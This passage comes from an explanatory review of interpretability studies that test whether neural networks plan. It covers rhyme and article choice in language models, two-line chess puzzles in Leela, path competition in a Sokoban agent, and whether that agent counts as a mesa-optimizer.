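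The first version of the paper called this last position the planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, it is just the end of the prompt, and the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models. Only one word is missing at the end of the prompt, so a network that computed nothing about the ending until it got there would respond in the same way.

In Haiku's couplet, by contrast, "like a starving" changed to "a powerful", even though those words come before the rhyme and nobody edited them directly. "Starving" suits a rabbit and "powerful" suits a habit, so the rhyme word seems to have shaped the words leading up to it.

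### Two definitions of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans a later token:

- *Future-token encoding.* The model has a feature that promotes the later token. To check, the researchers multiply the feature's vector by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every token, and see whether the later token is near the top.
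- *Precursor influence.* The researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's vector at an earlier position and let the model write on. The token it was about to write must change, at least one token between that one and the planned token must change, and the planned token must disappear.

They call it improvisation if a feature encodes the later token but matters only just before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" if the edit produces nonsense or the later token already appears in the prompt.

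*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also sets two conditions for planning. The first is *forward planning*, in which a representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept more than one token later. The second is *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning that the context prepares for the word and fits it.

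The two definitions can conflict in a simple case. Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". A feature for "accountant" is active at "is", and suppressing it makes the model write "a" and then some other word. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this is planning, because the feature causes "accountant" two tokens later and also causes the "an" that prepares for it. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because precursor influence requires a change between the next token and the planned one, and there is nothing between "an" and "accountant".

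In the carrot couplet, the disagreement could go the other way. When the researchers suppress "rabbit", the line still begins "His hunger was", but the words from "like" onward change and "rabbit" disappears. This is enough to show precursor influence. A change to "His hunger was gone by noon" would also have been enough, but it would explain little about why the model originally chose "like a starving". Hanna and Ameisen would still want to know whether those words made "rabbit" a better fit.

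Earlier, in 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine studied a looser question, whether language models compute information in advance because later tokens will need it. According to Nainani and colleagues, Wu's team found little sign of this in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. This preparation does not have to affect any of the words in between. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

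Hanna and Ameisen also show that being able to predict a future word from a model's activations doesn't mean one can control the word by changing them. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each of the models they tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

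### A small model that improvises

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No set of features met both of their conditions. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" and to words of compulsion such as "must". The researchers' working hypothesis is that these cues combine at the end of the line to select "habit", which is how a bundle of heuristics would find a rhyme. This is only one couplet, but it shows that a good rhyme is not evidence that the model planned it.

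The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. The model normally wrote a comma after the name of the list and then an instruction that ends in "1". When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", it closed the bracket where the comma should have been, and the program failed its tests. They labeled 13 of the 60 tasks they analyzed as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unlabeled.

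I would treat the 13 with some caution. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each edit, and a strong enough edit will often change several words at once. Their definition excludes edits that produce nonsense but doesn't require a comparison with equally strong edits to unrelated features. They also acknowledge that some features that passed promote one relevant token and nine that seem unrelated to the task.

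### Choosing "a" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient test because the model must choose before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". All five usually wrote "a" when it was right. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

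The researchers looked for features that represent the upcoming noun. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them made the models much better at it. Neither edit had much effect when the noun takes "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the models need information about the noun only to choose "an".

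They also ran two controls. In the first, they edited the same number of randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, and multiplying them didn't help. The second tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly toward "an" and so raises the score of "an" directly. They boosted the noun features but kept all the model's other features fixed, so only the direct effect remained. The boost now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

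Hanna and Ameisen also use sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. These sentences address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. The smaller models got the number right but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". Editing the number features again changed the verb where "is" was correct. Results were much weaker for the Spanish choice between "el" and "la", apparently because the models had few features for the coming noun.

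The results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". The right measure word depends on the noun. In ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for the upcoming noun and injected those for a noun from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the injected noun in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in the best. When they allowed only direct effects, the rates were about half as high. This is a counterfactual match, because the researchers could predict which measure word each edit should produce.

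Maar and colleagues tested articles in a different way, with 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "whale" or "elephant", and steered the activations at or near the end of the question toward the other noun. In all 23 models, steering shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the article that the new noun required. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steered models produced the other noun much less often than they did when the question called for it.

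A smaller experiment by the same group shows why a changed article or verb isn't enough evidence that the planned answer changed. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asked how many were left. With steering, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and answered 1 in 58% of cases. When the researchers put "is" in the prompt instead, it never answered 1, so the wrong number didn't come from the wrong verb. But this was the most favorable question. Across the ten test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time, almost entirely on this question. On the questions with the answer 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so the edit apparently changed the verb without changing the planned answer.

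### Steering the rhyme

For their main experiment, Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light" and words that rhyme with "sing". For each family, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines that end in that rhyme. The vector for steering from one rhyme to another was

*v* = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. In most of the 23 models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

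The researchers also tested whether the middle of the line leads to the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving only something like "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and asked the model to supply the missing word. Nothing in the remaining text indicated that the word should complete a rhyme. Without steering, all 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. With steering, they produced the new rhyme at close to the same rate. By this measure, steering had also changed the middle of the line to fit the new ending.

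Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker signs of this in Qwen3. At the end of each of 985 first lines, they multiplied the features for the old rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that the 14B model rhymed correctly in only about 60% of couplets without any edit. The words in the middle also changed, and in the larger models they changed more than random variation would explain.

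But in most cases the new words didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old words had. The researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the edited one, then asked the model to finish each line while they kept steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines. Changing the earlier words without making the new rhyme more likely would be enough for precursor influence, but it is not backward planning.

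Features in the Qwen3 models suggest that, when rhyming, the models write most of the line with little regard to its ending. A few words before the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. When the researchers activated these features early in the line, the models above 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

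The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because their tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering, so the model already has strong information about the rhyme, and the words in the middle may add little. Maar and colleagues remove both the first line and the steering, so even a weak hint in those words can have a visible effect. The hint may also be very short. One of their lines ended in "sun and rain" after steering, and "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain" without any preparation earlier in the line.

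Hanna and Ameisen did find some features that prepare for a word over a short distance. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". They strengthened such features while models continued simple children's stories, which don't rhyme. Sometimes the model wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream" or "in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained both the word and earlier wording adapted to fit it.

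### A future word or only its sound?

The Haiku experiment changed a specific word, while most of the rhyme experiments on open models change a sound that many words share. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models toward one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they got when steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models.

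A stored "-ight" sound is more like a constraint on the plan than a plan, because it rules out most endings but leaves open whether the line will end in "night", "light" or "bright". The sound can still influence the words in the middle of the line, for example by making "golden" more likely because it often comes before "light".

### The rhyme word and the line break

In Haiku, the edit worked at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether the same is true of 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, at either the last word or the line break, and counted how often the model produced a rhyme for "fear".

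The table gives this rate for the largest model in each family when they copied the activations in every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break mattered only in Gemma 3 27B. Copying a single layer's activations there redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the researchers used only five pairs of prompts. Replacing the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the intended rhyme, so the effect is specific to the rhyme word. Each prompt also contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment tests the final rhyme and provides little evidence about how the model composes a whole line.

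In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but copying those activations had almost no effect. These models apparently took the rhyme from the last word before the break instead.

Maar and colleagues' results largely agree. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line ending in such a word, when the model still has to write the rhyming line, but not at the line break after the second line, when the couplet is finished. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks.

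The position of the edit matters because the last word is part of the prompt. If an edit there makes the model treat "fright" as "fear", the model will rhyme with "fear" whether or not it plans, just as it would if someone had changed the word in the prompt. A line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else. That information is a better candidate for a plan, but it could still be a copy of the last word's sound.

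In Gemma 3 27B, it seems quite likely that the line break holds a copy of the last word's sound. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, three of which attend almost entirely from the line break to the last word. When they let the last word's edited activations affect the line break only through these five heads, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect. The five heads carry the sound to the line break, but this experiment doesn't show that the model has chosen a word by then.

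Maar and colleagues followed the information further in Gemma 2 9B. After a first line ending in "brick", the model's favored ending was "every trick", and steering toward another rhyme changed it to "sun and rain". They compared the scores of the words where the two endings begin. Without steering, "every" led "sun" by 2.6. With steering, "sun" led by 5.48, a shift of 8.08. When they removed the steering but gave two attention heads the outputs they had had under it, "sun" led by 4.61. The two heads therefore account for

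(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets, they accounted for 59% to 93%. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the choice of words only toward its end.

### Which models plan?

The papers give different answers to this question, largely because they require different things.

| Work | Models | Main requirement | Result |
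|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing a future token changes the tokens before it | Improvises the carrot couplet, plans in 13 of 60 programming tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | The words before the planned word prepare for it | Reliable for "an" only at 14B, little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering changes the rhyme or answer and the words before it | Present in all 23, stronger in larger models |
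| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Rhyme information at the line break affects the ending | Only Gemma 3 27B |

The last two rows are compatible. A model can take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, as most of Ma and Rui's models do, and still adapt a few words of the second line to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found partly working mechanisms in Qwen3 4B and 8B, where boosting the right features made the models output "an" more often. A model that fails a behavioral test may therefore still have some of the mechanisms for planning.

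In the papers that compare model sizes, planning is usually stronger in larger models. The papers tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is from 2024, so their results don't show the limit of what current models can do.

### A rhyme cue that triggers a word

A heuristic account can explain a good deal of this, and in its best version it accepts that the model has a plan. It would describe the carrot couplet like this:

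1. The end of "grab it" activates a rhyme sound.
2. The sound activates common words that fit it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". The carrot in the first line adds to "rabbit".
3. The stronger word makes phrases that often lead up to it more likely, such as "like a starving".
4. At the end of the line, the model writes the word.

Each step is a learned association. The model never predicts how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and compares it with one ending in "habit".

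A simpler version leaves out the third step and lets the rhyme take effect only at the end. It describes Gemma 2 2B's couplet well and most of the Qwen3 couplets fairly well. Haiku's rewritten line and the changes to articles and Chinese measure words are evidence against it as a general account, because in those cases a future word affected what the model wrote before it. Maar and colleagues' test with the missing last word is also evidence against it, though weaker if only the last two or three words adapt.

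These results are all consistent with the four-step version, which predicts that an injected word will change the phrase before it and that random edits will not. It also predicts what happened when Hanna and Ameisen blocked the indirect effects, because "accountant" would promote "an" through another learned rule. Even if the injected word had appeared in all 25 poems, the model could still have been following whichever word was strongest, like the plan executor in the maze.

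The most suggestive evidence for search is that several candidate words can be active at once, but rules that vote for words would produce the same pattern. Nainani and colleagues note that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku before the second line began. These could be two options generated by a search, or two words that had received votes. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" won instead. Voting would also explain this result. If "rabbit" had 6 votes and "habit" had 4, removing "rabbit" would leave "habit" with the most votes.

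Nainani and colleagues found a similar competition in a programming task that required a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains *n* + 2. The version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction training had features for both the "2" in that expression and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. So the correct formula was available to the model even when it wrote the wrong one. A search that evaluates formulas poorly could make this mistake, and so could a process that simply writes the more strongly activated token.

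## Tests of whether alternative plans are compared

Writing a new route into the Sokoban agent tests whether it acts on a plan, but that plan could be the only one it has. To compare plans, a network has to represent at least two candidates, either together or one after the other. It must also rank them, and editing the ranking should be able to change which one it chooses. Two rhyme words active at once in a language model are candidates, but their ranking may be only a difference in how strongly they are active.

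### Chess puzzles with two good lines

To find out whether the Leela network considers more than one line of play, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it divides its probability between two first moves. The main conditions were:

- Leela gives each of the two moves at least 30%, and one of them is correct.
- After either move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and then one third move at least 70%.
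- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- The solution is three moves long and doesn't end in mate, because Leela seems to process mates differently.
- The puzzle is hard for a weaker chess network.

Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. For each of these, Cruz made an altered board on which Leela rated the first moves of both lines, A and B, much lower. Cruz then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

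Copying activations from the altered board at the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. Copying them at the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect. Since the altered board is bad for both lines, the copied activations are unlikely to have supported A directly. More probably, they weakened B, which raised the odds of A.

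The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and they varied between the four groups Cruz reports, each with 36 to 111 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela noticeably favored one of the lines from the start, which may have limited the effects.

This is evidence that later moves on both lines matter to the choice, but any network that outputs probabilities will show some competition between moves. Leela gives each legal move a raw score *s* and converts the scores into probabilities:

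*p*(A) = *e*^*s*(A) / (*e*^*s*(A) + *e*^*s*(B) + the same term for every other move)

Suppose A starts at 50%, B at 40% and the other moves together at 10%. If corrupting B's third move lowers B's raw score by 1 and changes nothing else, B falls to about 20% and A rises to 67%. A's log odds rise from 0 to 0.70, although its raw score has not changed. Two unconnected pattern detectors, one for each tactic, would produce this result.

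A search could also compare lines only at this last step, by working out what each line leads to, writing the results into the raw scores and choosing the highest. Cruz's result is compatible with that, but it doesn't show that the scores come from predicted outcomes. The attention head L12H12, which links third moves to first moves, seems to handle the two lines mostly separately, so any comparison before the output probably happens elsewhere in the network.

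In the handmade positions with two possible mates, however, the head also connected the last move of one mate with the first move of the other. This could be part of a comparison, or it could be an error caused by an unfamiliar type of position.

In another ten puzzles, a single first move allows two different mates on the third move, and both mating squares reinforced that first move. As in the earlier example of a move with two winning lines, corrupting only one mating square should not affect the first move's support if the model uses search, but should reduce it if the model uses additive rules. Cruz examined only the attention head in these puzzles, so this prediction remains untested.

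A more direct test for an evaluation would be to improve one line's outcome instead of corrupting it. Suppose line A wins a knight and line B wins a pawn. Researchers could edit the activations so that the pawn at the end of line B registers as a rook, then read the raw scores. If Leela compares outcomes, B's score should rise above A's. It would also rise under a rule that accounts for the captured piece's value, but not under one that rewards any capture.

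### The search that researchers could not find

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that their Sokoban agent does not search, by their own definition of search, but they marked this finding as "low confidence". The agent's plan does change. In one level, their probe first showed a plan to move a box down and then right, and later showed a different route. But they found no sign that the agent holds two plans at once or has a mechanism for choosing between plans.

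The researchers looked specifically for the value of each plan. Besides its next move, the network outputs a forecast of future reward, and they trained probes to read this forecast from the activations. Probes on the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the forecast, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. If the network stored a separate value along each candidate route, maps of the single-square readings might have shown it, but the researchers saw no such pattern.

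They think the whole-board probe indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on. That count would be nearly enough to predict the reward. If we ignore the discount that training applies to later rewards, an agent with four boxes left to place and 20 steps to go will earn 4 + 10 − 2 = 12 points. With 30 steps to go, it will earn 11. The count gives the value of the agent's current plan but gives no information about the plans it rejected.

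Their other test used *thinking steps*, in which the agent sees the same board again and its chosen move has no effect. The agent can solve some levels only after several thinking steps. If it used the extra time to search, it might need more thinking steps on levels that take a search program more work. The researchers measured that work by counting the positions examined by A\*, a search algorithm that repeatedly examines the position with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. This count did not correlate with the number of thinking steps the agent needed.

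However, A\* examines positions one at a time. A process that explores many routes in parallel would take time proportional to the length of the solution, regardless of how many dead ends it explored. This is closer to what the researchers saw, since levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. They acknowledge that the agent might search with a different heuristic, and that the rest of their evidence fits either a search or a gradual refinement of one plan.

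### How paths grow and compete

Two years later, Taufeeque and colleagues did find two candidate paths in the network at the same time. The earlier probes were poorly suited to detecting alternatives because they were trained to predict where each box would eventually go, so a path the agent later rejected counted as an error. The path channels, which hold planned movements directly, also show routes the agent never takes.

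The researchers worked out how the paths form by reading the network's *kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a new value for each square from the values on that square and its neighbors. The process has five parts:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels on a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these fragments a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some continue in a straight line and others make turns. The straight ones have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
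3. **Stopping.** Targets, boxes and walls add negative values, which keep a path from running past its end or into an obstacle.
4. **Backtracking.** When a path runs into a wall, the extending kernels carry the negative values back along it. The path weakens, and an alternative can grow in its place.
5. **Choosing.** If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each direction's channel reduces the other's activation. The stronger one wins.

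Only the channels for roughly the next ten moves compete in this way, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both paths appear in the channels almost immediately, with similar strength at the box's square. By the end of the calculations for the second move, the network has settled on "down", because the weights with which "down" reinforces itself are slightly larger than those for "right".

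A simplified version shows how mutual suppression turns a small lead into a decision. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of two paths, and suppose that at each stage

*a*′ = 1.2*a* − 0.5*b*
*b*′ = 1.2*b* − 0.5*a*

with any negative result set to zero. The weights here are invented. If the paths start at 0.60 and 0.50, they go to 0.47 and 0.30, then to 0.41 and 0.13, and at the next stage the weaker one disappears. Without the suppression, both would simply keep growing.

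Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, and both paths then stayed active. This is good evidence that those connections select between the paths, although it comes from a single level. Most of the four other agents they trained have the same pattern of weights, in which each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. In the main agent, the pattern appeared after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

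The network therefore has two candidate paths and a way of choosing the stronger one. Whether this counts as comparing plans depends on what makes a path strong.

### What weakens a path

Obstacles are one influence, which the researchers traced in a 20-by-20 level where the path growing backward from the target reaches a junction. The path continues straight, meets a wall, turns and meets another wall. Negative values then travel back from the second wall and weaken the path at the junction, so a path that turns there replaces it. The new path joins the one growing from the box, which completes a solution to the level.

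In this case the network follows one route until it fails and then develops another, rather than comparing two finished plans. The forced-positive test on 512 levels, described earlier, supports this account of backtracking. In channels for distant moves, making a negative value positive usually kept the planned step beside it from fading. The edit worked less often in channels for the next few moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the other uses of negative values there, such as suppressing rival directions.

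However, changing −0.6 to +0.6 both removes the negative value and adds a positive one, which the extending kernels will spread to the neighboring square. The planned step might therefore survive even if the negative value was not what had weakened it. Setting the value to zero would be a cleaner test. The measure of success was the strength of one planned step, so the results also don't show how often the edit changed which route the agent chose.

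### When the longer path wins

The agent gets less reward for every extra step, so it should prefer short paths, and it usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it does so without measuring length, because a short path normally connects first and then suppresses the others. If both ends of a path grow by one square per stage, a 7-square path connects after 4 stages and a 13-square path after 7.

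In the memory edit mentioned earlier, the researchers left each path two squares short of completion, which removed the short path's head start. Both paths then reached the target, and the 13-square path won because it arrived with stronger activation. When they left the long path three squares short and the short path two, the short path won.

One missing square was therefore enough to change the network's choice. A test of comparison should look for this kind of result, in which changing how the paths rank changes which one the network selects. But the researchers changed the ranking by how soon each path would be complete. The network still chose the long path even though it takes six more pushes than the short one, which lowers the score by 0.6 points. The test used one hand-built level, but it separates two explanations that lead to the same predictions in nearly all ordinary play.

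The researchers also say they can't explain why moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the agent chooses, even when this doesn't affect which plan is best. Such details could affect a race between paths if they change how quickly or strongly a path grows, but they shouldn't affect a procedure that calculates the reward for each plan.

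### Does a race count as evaluation?

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds the shortest path without comparing path lengths. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on, and returns the first path that reaches the goal. If someone wrote most of a long path into its memory beforehand, it could return the long path too. Programmers would still call it a search, so the result with the 13-square path can't by itself show that the agent doesn't search.

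The network generates several paths and selects one, as the 2024 definition of search requires. The definition also requires the selected plan to have the highest value, and whether the agent meets this requirement depends on what counts as a value. If "connects first" counts, the agent searches, at least in levels like the one with two equal paths. If a value has to measure how good the outcome would be, the agent doesn't meet the definition, because both routes put the box on the same target and the network doesn't detect that one is less efficient.

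The 2026 paper's list of four components leads to a similar problem, because it separates the heuristic that guides exploration from the value function that determines the final choice. In the Sokoban network, path strength serves both functions, since the network extends a strong path further and also chooses it over competing paths.

Bush and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy, because it does not require two finished plans and it counts rejecting a blocked route as evaluation. They also give examples in which their agent seems to do more than reject blocked routes. In one, the agent first plans to push a box down into a corridor and along it to a target. The route is short and no wall blocks it, but the box would seal the corridor, and the agent could then reach neither the side it has to push from nor another box and target beyond. Within a few stages of calculation, the agent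 changes its plan to a longer route.

In another example, the agent at first plans to push two boxes onto the same target. One of them can't go anywhere else, and the plan soon sends the other to a different target. A race won by the first complete path would explain neither correction, since the rejected routes were short and passable. The network might be predicting what each push would lead to, or it might have learned to put negative values at corridor entrances and on targets that another box is about to fill. These examples come from using probes to read plans in levels that the researchers designed for the purpose, so they can't show which explanation is right.

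The corridor levels where Bush's agent blocks its own way fit the idea of a race with later corrections. The path for the push that blocks the agent is only one square long, so it is complete almost at once. The agent succeeds when it has to wait before moving, which suggests that the quickest path can still lose if the network has time to detect a conflict with another box.

Sometimes the agent never corrects its plan. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw their agent push a box onto a target, take it off to make room for a second box, and keep alternating between the two. Each box's path makes sense by itself, but together the paths can't solve the level. Although the researchers say this is rare, it suggests that the network chooses paths for individual boxes and has no reliable score for the whole plan.

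A fourth standard is based only on behavior. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which introduced this type of agent, looks for three properties expected of a planner: coping with a vast number of different layouts, learning from relatively little data, and performing better with extra time to compute. The first suggests planning because a simple learned function should struggle to give accurate answers for all the layouts, while a planner can work out each answer when it needs it. The agent has all three properties, and would have them whether it ranked plans by reward or let them race.

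### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

In the 2026 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues make the bolder claim that their work settles whether mesa-optimizing agents exist. They say they can point to this agent's planning process and its learned value function.

Taufeeque and colleagues base the second part of the claim on the activations in the path channels. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation, both spread along the paths, and the network picks the path with the stronger activation. This resembles a *Q function*, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected reward for taking an action in a given situation. They acknowledge that the resemblance is incomplete. A Q function trained on this game's rewards should give lower values to longer paths, but the path activations do not encode length. The fixed preference for "down" over "right" is also unrelated to reward.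 In their talk slides, they call the mechanism "sort of a value function", which seems about right.

The network's reward forecast takes path length into account, probably by counting the active squares in the path channels. But the network computes this forecast from the paths and doesn't feed it back into them, so the forecast can't determine which path the network chooses.

The group's use of "mesa-optimizer" is also broader than its definition of search. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about the 2024 work, calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, although the paper leaned against explicit search. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the research that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that marks the dead ends in a maze and fills them in, back to the nearest junction, until only the route to the goal is left. Those mazes have exactly one path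 between any two points, so there is never a second plan to compare. The post still calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points it receives, but adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable systems.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' original definition, the search must also be guided by an internal objective. The Sokoban agent arguably meets this definition. It develops several paths, its channels mark the targets, and paths that connect a box to a target survive while blocked ones fade. On this reading, its objective is to get boxes onto targets, and the order in which paths connect is part of how it searches. A stricter reader could reply that nothing in the network scores a finished plan, and that growing paths until one connects is a good heuristic for a game in which every step counts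 equally.

The answer affects what researchers could learn by looking for a goal inside the network. They would find the targets, but they would not find the agent's preference for short routes in the values of its paths, because that preference comes from how fast the paths grow. A description of the agent's goal based on those values would correctly predict that it pushes boxes onto targets, but not that it takes the shorter of two open routes.

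## Tests on new situations and new edits

There are three ways to check whether an explanation of a network that seems to plan generalizes, and it is easy to run them together:

1. The network handles a new situation, such as a Sokoban level with more boxes than it met in training.
2. A known edit works in a new situation.
3. An edit of a new kind has the effect that the proposed algorithm predicts.

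A bundle of heuristics can often pass the first test, which involves no edits. For example, a rule against pushing boxes into corners is as useful with six boxes as with four.

Testing an intervention in new situations can show that a representation keeps its meaning there. Bush and colleagues took their vectors from probes trained on ordinary levels, and intervening with those vectors still redirected the agent in handmade levels. But an agent that only carries out a plan, without searching for one, would pass this test too.

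The third test is the most demanding for a heuristic account. Researchers usually find a network's rules by watching how it responds to certain inputs and edits, so the list of rules fits those results from the start. If a new situation doesn't fit, they can add a rule. But an edit that strengthens one set of connections, for example, changes how the parts work together. Researchers can't predict the effect from a list of rules unless it also describes how the rules are connected. If it does, and their prediction is correct, that should count as much in favor of the heuristic account as it would for any other.

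### Extra boxes, a missing player and changing walls

Bush and colleagues used their probes to read the agent's plans in levels unlike any in its training. Some levels had five or six boxes and targets instead of four. Others had no player, so nothing could move. In both cases, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers added a wall across an obvious route after the level had started, the plan changed to avoid it. They also report successful planning in levels where a wall disappeared and opened a better route.

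These are a few handmade examples of each type, so they don't show how often the agent succeeds. In some levels without a player, the network formed a plan and lost it many steps later, and the researchers can't explain why.

The missing player is the most informative change, because rules that depend on the player's position would lack their input. The result suggests that the network computes box routes from the boxes, targets and walls alone. It doesn't show that the network compares routes, since connections that extend paths from boxes and targets would produce the same result.

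### Larger levels

The agent's memory applies the same weights at every square, so it can run on a board of any size, but the module that turns the memory into a move needs a board of exactly 10 by 10 squares, including the surrounding walls. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this module of about 800,000 parameters with a 135-parameter probe. The probe estimates the next move at each square and combines the estimates across the board. On medium-difficulty levels, it chose the same move as the original module 77.9% of the time.

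They then tried the agent on a public collection of Sokoban levels, without any retraining.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Some of the levels it solved had nearly four times the area of those in training. The drop from 45% to 13% probably overstates the effect of size, because the collection's levels also differ in difficulty. In one easy set, the agent solved 14 of the 19 large levels, while in another it solved none of 48. The new output module must also cause some failures, since a single wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

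In zig-zag levels, the agent has to push boxes through a series of long vertical lanes to reach the targets on the other side. These levels are a cleaner test of size because the route is straightforward and a larger level only makes it longer. The agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

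### Strengthening the connections that extend paths

The path-extension circuit may explain these failures. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in a large level, the path in the path channels weakened as it grew and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the circuit's connections only strong enough for small boards, so strengthening them should let the network hold longer paths.

After the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the agent's memory by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level they had used to study backtracking. The original network could solve that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

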